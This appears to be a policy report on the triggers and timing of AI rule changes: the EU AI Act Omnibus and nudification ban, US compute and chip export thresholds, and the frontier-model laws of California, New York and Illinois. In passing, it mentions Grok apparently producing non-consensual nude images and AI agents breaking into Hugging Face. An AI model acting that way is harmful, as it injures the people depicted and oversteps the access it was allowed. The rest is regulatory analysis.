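The Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built into very large online platforms, which include X. This was not a response to the Grok scandal, since the Commission had proposed it in November, weeks earlier.

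The AI Act's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after its adoption, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps off their services.

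The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft on that day, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore had to obey the ban before its official interpretation was final, although the lack of guidance had been one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The ban is much simpler than those duties, which justifies some of the difference in treatment. But the difference also suggests that legislators will tolerate unfinished guidance when they regard the harm as urgent.

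### The review dates stayed the same

The Omnibus did not change the review dates in Article 112. It added only a requirement that the Commission report on the new delegated powers by late October 2030.

The Omnibus moved the application dates but not the review dates, so the reviewers will have less to study. When the evaluation of the whole Act falls due in August 2029, the duties for stand-alone systems will have applied for 20 months instead of 36, and those for products for 12 instead of 24. The Omnibus also requires no formal check before December 2027 on whether the standards are ready, so the law provides no scheduled occasion to discover in good time if they are late again.

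### What set off each change

The most likely trigger for the postponement is the old application date of August 2026. The Commission drafted the measure almost nine months before that date, which is consistent with this explanation because the deadline had been known since 2024. The recitals cite the date, and the amendments replace it with later ones. Without it, Parliament and the Council would not have needed to finish in July.

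It is hard to tell whether the EU postponed duties because standards were late or because of the competitiveness campaign. Companies had also asked for a pause in the duties for general-purpose models, but the Commission published a code of practice and guidelines in July 2025, and those duties began on time that August. The EU postponed the duties that still lacked supporting material, which suggests that readiness determined which ones it postponed. The comparison is imperfect, because by November 2025 a pause for general-purpose models would have meant suspending duties already in force. The campaign may still have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act, and it better explains the cuts unrelated to standards.

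The timing suggests that Grok prompted the ban, which was absent from the November proposal but appeared in both negotiating positions by March. The ban's content also fits this explanation, especially its rule for systems that were not designed to make the prohibited images. The official reasons leave the cause uncertain, because the recitals never name Grok and also cite the yearly review of banned practices.

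That review alone is unlikely to have led to the ban. One had been due in August 2025, when nudification apps were already common, yet the Commission's proposal three months later did not include a ban. However, the EU might well have adopted one eventually even without the Grok scandal. The British government had announced a plan to outlaw nudification tools in December 2025, shortly before the scandal.

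The scandal is a likely trigger for the ban, since the EU would probably not have passed it in July 2026 otherwise. The high-risk deadline also helped to determine the date, because Parliament and the Council could add the ban to a bill that they already had to pass by August. If the scandal had come a year earlier, they would have had to wait for the Commission to propose an amendment.

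## Compute and chip thresholds in United States federal rules

Most federal AI rules in the United States have come from the president or the Commerce Department, who can change them without a vote in Congress, whereas the EU's Parliament and Council had to agree on every date in the Omnibus. This section covers the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which the Biden administration used first for reporting and later for exports, and the performance limits that determine which AI chips a company needs a licence to sell abroad.

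Export rules are especially quick to make. Most federal regulators have to publish a proposal and consider comments before a rule takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security from this, so it can skip the proposal and issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the bureau collects comments. The bureau explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that six months' notice of its 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

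### An instruction to update the threshold

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to define which models developers had to report and to update the definition regularly. Until the department issued its first definition, the threshold for most models was 10^26 operations used in training. Developers of models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models and the results of their safety tests.

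In September 2024, more than ten months later, the bureau proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and kept the threshold at 10^26. This was an ordinary proposal with a comment period, and the bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He revoked the order that day, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

The change of government clearly triggered the repeal. The Republican platform had promised it in July 2024, and Trump carried it out as soon as he could. The growth of training compute played no part. According to Kumar and Manning's figures, no released model had passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, although developers also had to report planned training runs.

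Like the European Commission, the Commerce Department could change its threshold without a legislative vote and had instructions to keep it up to date, but it left the threshold unchanged.

### A threshold that follows the best open model

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It again used 10^26 operations, this time as the threshold for controlling exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards more easily.

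Developers would have needed a licence to send a model's unpublished weights abroad if they had trained the model with at least 10^26 operations. The bureau would normally have refused the licence, but it made an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries if they met security requirements. It exempted models below the threshold because their weights were already stored around the world and government experts expected the next generation to be considerably more dangerous.

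The bureau also built in an adjustment. It exempted any closed model trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best open model, judged by a range of common benchmarks. In effect, the threshold was

*T* = max(10^26, *C*),

where *C* is the compute needed to match the best open model. If *C* rose to 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer need a licence.

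The reasoning was that nobody has much reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download. The Diffusion rule's threshold differs from the self-adjusting thresholds that Heim and Koessler discuss, which follow the largest training run. A bigger closed model would not have changed the rule's threshold, but a single company could have raised it for everyone by publishing a strong model. If that company had been Chinese, the bureau would have had to relax a security control because of a foreign competitor's decision, though keeping the control would have achieved little by then.

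The adjustment could only raise the threshold from 10^26, so it would not have covered smaller models that better algorithms had made dangerous. The bureau acknowledged that better measures than compute might appear, and committed to considering them.

### A rule neither enforced nor repealed

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion rule, two days before the 15 May deadline for exporters to comply, so nobody found out how well the adjustment worked. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department argued that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the department told its staff not to enforce the rule and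 said that a formal notice and a replacement would follow.

The formal repeal took another 18 months. In the meantime the Diffusion rule stayed in the regulations, which caused trouble for exporters. The bureau had rewritten the paragraph containing a 2023 licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Once the bureau stopped enforcing the new paragraph, it was unclear whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

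The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026, more than a year after the rollback was announced, that license requirements for advanced chips extend to entities headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity that the unfinished rollback had created.

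The delay may also have harmed national security. *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report carried in The Standard, blames it for letting billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies. The Diffusion rule required a licence for such chips worldwide, so the bureau would at least have seen these sales. But it had planned to approve sales to most countries up to a quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so some of the chips would probably have gone to the same data centres anyway.

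### The voluntary testing order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). Because the scheme is voluntary, this report doesn't count it as a rule change.

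The order was surprising for an administration that had resisted most AI regulation and tried to block state AI laws. Mondaq (2026) attributes the shift to new frontier models. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) also points to growing attention to what such models could do in cyberattacks. The AI agent intrusions of July 2026 had not yet happened, so the government was responding to what the models could do rather than to a particular attack.

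An order was ready for Trump to sign on 21 May, but he called off the signing. binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, quotes him as saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead in AI. He signed a revised version twelve days later. Officials drafted an order because of the concern about cyberattacks, and Trump's reluctance may help to explain why companies can decline to take part.

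Some voluntary testing already existed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) traces it to the Biden administration's agreements with developers, which the government continued through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Voluntary testing therefore continued after the change of administration, even though the mandatory reports ended.

### Chips designed around the limits

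The first chip limits date from 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to sell China any chip that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The processing score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The data exchange rate mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

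Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second. A chip that did not meet both conditions was exempt. In November 2022, about a month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It followed in March 2023 with the H800, a similar version of its faster H100.

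Both chips were legal and still very useful for training. The bureau didn't name them when it revised the limits in October 2023, but it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped connection speed from the test, so slowing a chip's connections no longer exempted it. A processing score of 4,800, now called total processing performance (TPP), was enough alone to bring a chip under control.

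The bureau also tried to prevent buyers from replacing one controlled chip with several smaller ones, each with a TPP below 4,800. It added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its performance density was 5.92 or more.

Nvidia's A100, for example, has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 / 826 = 6.04. If Nvidia cut the design in half, each part would have a TPP of 2,496 and an area of 413 square millimetres, but the density would still be 6.04. To get below 5.92, Nvidia would have to spread the same processing power over more silicon, which costs more.

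A second tier covered less powerful chips. A chip could fall in this tier with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could often sell these chips to China after notifying the bureau. Chips not made for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800, so most gaming hardware was not covered.

Evasion probably prompted the new metric. The bureau had asked for comments on the 2022 rule, so it would probably have revised it somewhat anyway. However, the comments were largely about unclear calculations, which a clearer formula would have fixed. The A800 and H800 better explain why the bureau dropped the connection limit altogether. The new rule also extended the controls to more countries, partly because Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

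### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Both are just below the lower tier's limits of 2,400 and 3.2, so the chip needed neither a licence nor a notification. The limits did not cover memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it good at running trained models.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell the H20 chip to China. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. By July the government had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. The government had changed its position within about three months without changing the published performance limits.

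The next decision concerned the much more powerful H200 chip. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), Trump approved sales of the chip on 8 December 2025 in return for 25% of each sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the formal change 38 days later, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then the bureau had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. It would now decide case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

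The bureau kept the old limit, so exporters still need a licence for chips that score 4,800 or more. But a chip with more than four times that score can now qualify for sale to China. Exporters must show that the sales won't delay orders from American customers, and they may ship no more than half as many units to China as to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment.

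In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Officials could have given the same reason for tightening the limits in 2023. The sequence of events suggests instead that the president's decision triggered the change. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the government simultaneously raised tariffs on chips with the same performance limits, which suggests that revenue mattered too.

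### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. In October 2023, the bureau cited reports of this practice and asked for comments on possible rules for cloud providers. It didn't issue the rule aimed at the practice until 16 November 2026.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the new threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100 chips. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that will provide more than this to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and formally repeals the Diffusion rule.

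Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over his connection to an executive at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that his resignation increased concern about rented chips in Southeast Asia. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* also cites the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China as background, but notes that the rule does not mention the Megaspeed investigation.

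Evasion explains the rule as a whole better than the scandal does. The scandal probably can't explain most of the content, because a week is very little time to write a rule this detailed and the problem it addresses was three years old. The scandal may explain the rule's date, since the Commerce Department was under pressure to show that it was acting, but without evidence of when officials finished the draft, this is only a possibility.

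### The promise of annual updates

In October 2023, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* cited press reports that the chip rules would be updated at least once a year. The bureau itself set no date, saying only that it intended to review the controls "on a regular basis" and that some limits might need re-evaluation.

If every published rule counts as an update, the bureau kept to the annual schedule. It issued clarifications in April 2024, five months after the new metric took effect, and eased sales to approved data centres six months later. It added limits on high-speed memory in December 2024. It published the Diffusion rule six weeks later and a rule on checks by chip manufacturers the next day. The H200 rule followed almost exactly a year later, and the remote-access rule ten months after that.

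These revisions mostly kept the 2023 performance limits. The bureau still used 4,800 and 5.92 in January 2025, and the H200 rule added looser limits for reviewing licences without replacing the 2023 ones. The triggers for the three 2024 revisions are also hard to identify, so the only measurable lags are the gaps between them. The promise may have encouraged the bureau to keep working on the rules, but it doesn't explain the bureau's choice of changes.

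The Diffusion rule would have made some updates automatic. It set quotas for approved data-centre operators in most countries, which rose every quarter from 633 million TPP per company and country at the start of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. The increases were meant to keep these operators about a year behind the largest training clusters. The bureau would then have reviewed the quotas annually. Companies could have planned around this schedule, but the next government did not keep it.

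### How fast the rules changed

| Change | Likely trigger | From trigger to rule | From rule to application |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023: new chip metric | Nvidia's A800, November 2022 | 11 months | 1 month |
| January 2025: Diffusion rule | Possibly the coming change of government | 10 weeks after the election | 4 months, but never enforced |
| January 2025: Executive Order 14110 revoked | Change of government | Same day | Same day |
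| April 2025: licence for the H20 | Unclear | Unknown | Immediate |
| January 2026: case-by-case review for the H200 | President's decision, December 2025 | 38 days | Same day |
| November 2026: remote access | Evasion, known by October 2023 | 37 months | On publication, with 90 days for existing operators |
| November 2026: Diffusion rule repealed | Change of government, January 2025 | 22 months | On publication |

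The Diffusion rule's trigger is uncertain because the bureau had been studying the subject for a year. The election can therefore explain only when the bureau published the rule. A week later, the rule would have needed the new president's support.

Several of these changes were much faster than the EU's eight-month Omnibus. The long delays are harder to explain, because the executive branch did not have to wait for Congress to vote. Officials can still disagree about what to do, however. Closing the remote-access gap meant restricting sales by American companies to friendly countries, and repealing the Diffusion rule became tied to replacing it.

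The same powers also let the bureau undo rules easily. In September 2025 it extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. Six weeks after publishing that rule, it suspended it for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025). The suspension was a concession in a trade truce with China, although the bureau had justified the rule on security grounds.

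Frequent reversals weaken a rule even before anyone repeals it, because companies that expect a repeal have less reason to prepare. Exporters who spent money preparing for the Diffusion rule in the spring of 2025 lost that money when Trump cancelled the rule, while those who expected the cancellation and did nothing avoided the expense.

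## Frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois

State laws on AI need a legislature's vote, unlike the federal rules on chips and models. Even so, between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws that impose duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general models. No AI system had caused a catastrophe by then. Illinois's governor signed the last of the three laws on 6 July 2026, ten days before the public learned that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

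### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024, a little over three months after President Biden's executive order on AI. The bill used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations but covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train.

A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit their plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. It would have required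 developers to get a yearly outside audit and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and cloud providers to check customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

The drafters expected the threshold to become outdated. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the state's Government Operations Agency would have issued regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, to update the definition of a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them, but the legislature would not have had to vote again. The European Commission has a similar power to update its 10^25 threshold, but no deadline for using it.

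Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a company used its system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that any framework had to rest on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

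But Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. After writing this, he would have found it hard to veto a second bill just because no serious harm had occurred yet.

### The expert report of June 2025

Newsom turned to a group of experts led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. The group published its final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

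*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) summarises the report's proposed approach. Companies have much of the relevant technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own safety practices. In return, they must disclose the evidence behind those practices, and public bodies get the means to check the companies' claims. Cuéllar co-wrote the paper, so its account is sympathetic.

The approach is meant to deal with a shortage of evidence. Legislators who act early may write ineffective rules into law, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Disclosure duties are a sensible response because they cost companies fairly little if the risks turn out to be small and inform the state if the risks turn out to be large. Disclosure helps less if the harm comes suddenly, since publishing a safety plan doesn't prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model.

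Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing. He rewrote it in July, a month after the experts' final report. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency "perhaps gave the green light". A California Legislature analysis records further amendments on 5 September. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

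None of the seven triggers listed in the first section fits SB 53 very well, but the best candidate is the experts' report. The law's findings, which appear in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), cite both the report and testimony from legislative hearings, and the law's main duties match the report's approach. Wiener would probably have tried to pass a bill in 2025 anyway, since he had tried in 2024. It is less clear that Newsom would have signed it without advice from experts he had chosen.

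If the report was the trigger, all three lags were short. Wiener had a new draft within about a month, Newsom signed it less than three months later, and the duties began three months after that, on 1 January 2026. The process was fast partly because legislators had already spent a year debating the subject over SB 1047.

### What SB 53 kept and what it gave up

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
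|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations |
| Safety plan | Required before training | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to turn the model off | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
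| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Cloud providers | Must check certain customers | No such duty |
| Maximum penalty | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Updating the threshold | Yearly regulations | Yearly recommendations to the legislature |

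Dropping the ban on release was probably the most important concession. SB 1047 would have let the state argue in court that a company should not have released a model at all, whereas under SB 53 a company decides which risks are acceptable and the state can penalise it for hiding or breaking its own policy. SB 53's penalties are also much lower. Since SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, its maximum penalty for a first harmful violation would have been roughly $10 million or more, at least ten times the maximum under SB 53.

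The enacted law does add some provisions. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that all frontier developers must publish a transparency report. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. These summaries could matter a great deal if companies use their most capable models for months before releasing them. Safety employees can themselves sue an employer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

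Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* calls SB 53 a "strategic shift" after criticism of SB 1047's heavy mandates. That seems to explain Newsom's change of mind better than the objections in his veto message do. SB 53 still relies on a threshold of 10^26 operations and still ignores how companies use their models. According to its own findings, smaller developers' models may pose a catastrophic risk in future, and the state may then need more legislation. If the threshold had been Newsom's main objection in 2024, he should have objected to it again in 2025.

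A more charitable reading is that Newsom could have been sincere about the threshold and still have found it tolerable in a milder law. A crude threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light. If a harmless model crosses 10^26 operations, the milder law requires its developer to publish some documents, whereas SB 1047 would also have required audits and a shutdown capability.

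The milder law may also go out of date more slowly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. Large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year, so safety practices can change without a new statute. The weakness is that a company can also relax its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification, though doing so may embarrass it.

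### SB 53's review clause

The 10^26 threshold itself cannot change so easily. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out the review clause, which requires that department to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether and how to update three definitions:

- "Frontier model", which contains the compute threshold.
- "Frontier developer", which depends on the first definition.
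- "Large frontier developer", which contains the $500 million revenue test.

The department must consider comments from academics, companies, the open-source community and public bodies. It must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold meets these criteria better than a test of what a model can do, so the department seems more likely to recommend changing the number than replacing the kind of threshold.

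It must also follow any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. Federal law currently offers little to follow, because the Trump administration has withdrawn both federal rules that used 10^26 operations. In a November 2026 summary, the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes that several bipartisan proposals for federal duties have not yet become law.

The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports, showed no filing of the first recommendation by early August 2026, almost five months before the deadline. The department accepted comments only until 1 June, so commenters could not have discussed the Hugging Face intrusion. The department can still consider the intrusion, since the clause requires it to assess "recent evidence and developments".

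Even a firm recommendation will not change the three definitions on its own, because they are set by statute and the clause gives the department no power to amend them by regulation. After the department sends its report to the legislature, a member must introduce a bill, both houses must pass it, and the governor must sign it or the legislature must override his veto. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the recommendation is due. A year is long enough for the largest training runs to grow several times over.

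This delay probably matters less in California than in the EU. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the number of models above 10^26 operations roughly doubles during 2027, but many of the new ones will come from companies that already have a published framework. Those companies will need to write more transparency reports, but not a new framework. An outdated threshold would mainly hurt smaller developers that newly cross it, or the public if models below it become dangerous.

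The law Newsom signed is harder to update than SB 1047, the bill he vetoed, although his veto message called adaptability "critical". SB 1047 would have required an agency to issue new regulations every year, so the agency could have changed the threshold without a new statute. The Department of Technology has no such power under the signed law. The agency might still have missed its deadline or kept the same threshold, as the European Commission and the US Commerce Department kept theirs.

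The review is also narrow. The department has to examine which companies the law covers, but not what the law requires of them. For example, it does not have to consider whether 15 days is too long to report an incident or whether California should require audits.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025). It did so a few days before the California experts published their final report and about a month before Wiener rewrote SB 53, so New York can't have copied the original act from SB 53. The bill was closer to SB 1047. It banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among the bill's requirements.

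The legislature did not send the bill to Governor Kathy Hochul until 9 December. She signed it later that month, but only after legislators had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". New York governors often settle disputes over a bill by signing it and having the legislature amend it early in the next session.

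The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) amended the RAISE Act by repealing the original article and replacing it with one based largely on California's SB 53. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. New York adopted California's revenue test and dropped the audit and the ban on release.

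The amendment also delayed the act's duties by nine months. They would have begun in March 2026, 90 days after the act became law, but will now begin on 1 January 2027. The delay affected New Yorkers less than it might have, because the same companies already had to publish frameworks under California's SB 53. During those months, New Yorkers mainly lost the requirements in the RAISE Act that go further than SB 53.

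New York kept its shorter 72-hour reporting period, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls "a marked departure" from California's 15 days. Large developers must also register with the state every two years and pay for the law's administration. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, rather than the attorney general, will receive the companies' reports.

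Unlike California's Department of Technology, this office may add reporting or publication requirements by regulation if it decides that more information would improve safety and transparency. For instance, it could require companies to send it more detail after an incident without asking the legislature. The law doesn't expressly let it change the 10^26 threshold or the revenue test, but it can recommend amendments to them in a yearly report. The reports start in January 2028 and must also describe the incidents the office has reviewed.

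### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois legislators copied California more directly. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, an earlier bill with the same title as the eventual law, included a review of the definitions by a state technology department and a public computing service called ILCompute. California's SB 53 has both provisions (its computing service is called CalCompute). The eventual Illinois law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), has neither.

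LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that SB 315 had passed the Illinois legislature by 29 May 2026, with sponsors from both parties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the bill's compute and revenue thresholds as "materially identical" to those in California and New York. Other parts follow New York's law, including the 72-hour reporting period, the registration duty and the fees. The yearly report must contain "recommended updates to this Act, if any", which is New York's wording with one word changed.

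The main addition is an annual independent audit, required from 1 January 2028. Every large developer must hire an auditor, give it access to unredacted documents and publish a summary of the findings. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

Illinois requires an independent audit of whether a frontier developer has complied with its duties on frameworks and disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* presents this as the first mandate for independent safety audits of frontier models, but the audit checks only compliance, so an auditor could approve a company that has faithfully followed a weak framework. The audit should still make it harder for a company to publish one policy and follow another, which California and New York have no independent way to detect.

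Illinois's audit requirement was new among the laws due to take effect, but SB 1047 would have required an audit, as did New York's original RAISE Act. The New York version required developers to keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, and Illinois uses almost the same period. Legislatures can evidently reuse provisions that others have dropped.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
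|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for large developers | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Review provision | Yearly recommendations on three definitions, first due by 1 January 2027 | Yearly report with any recommended updates, from 1 January 2028 | Yearly report with any recommended updates, first due by 1 January 2029 |

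All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Illinois also lets its regulator adapt the law without new legislation. If federal rules or guidance impose equivalent duties, including audits, the regulator can designate them, and a company that follows them counts as complying with the Illinois law. New York has a similar provision, but only for incident reports. These provisions let a state defer to equivalent or stricter federal rules, but they don't help it respond when technology changes and the federal government does nothing.

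### Copying as a trigger

Copying is a likely trigger for the Illinois law. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says that the bill was modelled on the laws of California and New York, and the shared definitions and phrases confirm it. Illinois legislators might have regulated frontier models eventually, but they would have been unlikely to choose the same two numbers by May 2026 without a text to copy.

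Copying explains less of what happened in New York. The state's legislature had already passed a frontier model bill when SB 53 was still about whistleblowers and computing, and Hochul's concerns would probably have led to some amendment even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53. But New York did draw on California's law when it amended the act. That law may also have made Hochul more willing to sign, because companies would not have to prepare for two quite different sets of rules.

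A common cause, such as rapid progress in AI or the lack of a federal law, would not have produced matching sentences, though it may have made legislators interested in the subject. Other states also responded differently. Connecticut, for example, adopted a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam.

The threshold of 10^26 operations began as a provisional figure in Biden's executive order. California's SB 1047 copied it, and three states have since enacted it in statutes that only legislatures can amend. As a result, the threshold has outlasted the order, which has been revoked.

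Using the same threshold in all three states also makes it harder to change. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 would be exempt there but still covered in New York and Illinois. Its developer would save little until all three states had acted. The first recommendations arrive in different years, so each legislature will have a reason to wait and see what the others do. But a well-argued recommendation from California could serve all three states, as SB 53 did.

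### SB 813 and AB 1405

California enacted two more laws on 9 September 2026, less than two months after the public learned of the intrusion. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 sets up a system for designating independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

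Both bills were much older than the intrusion. FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2025) shows that the bill was introduced on 21 February 2025 and passed the Senate on 27 January 2026. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that it started as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Senator Jerry McNerney soon replaced that text with a plan for private organisations to certify AI models. The central idea of AB 1405 is to enrol AI auditors with the Government Operations Agency, and this was already in the bill by spring 2025.

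The first version of SB 813 to address AI would have let a company use its model's certification as a defence if the model injured someone. Consumer lawyers objected that victims would lose their rights if the certifier's standards were poor, and a committee analysis warned that certifiers competing for business might lower their standards. McNerney reduced the defence to a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

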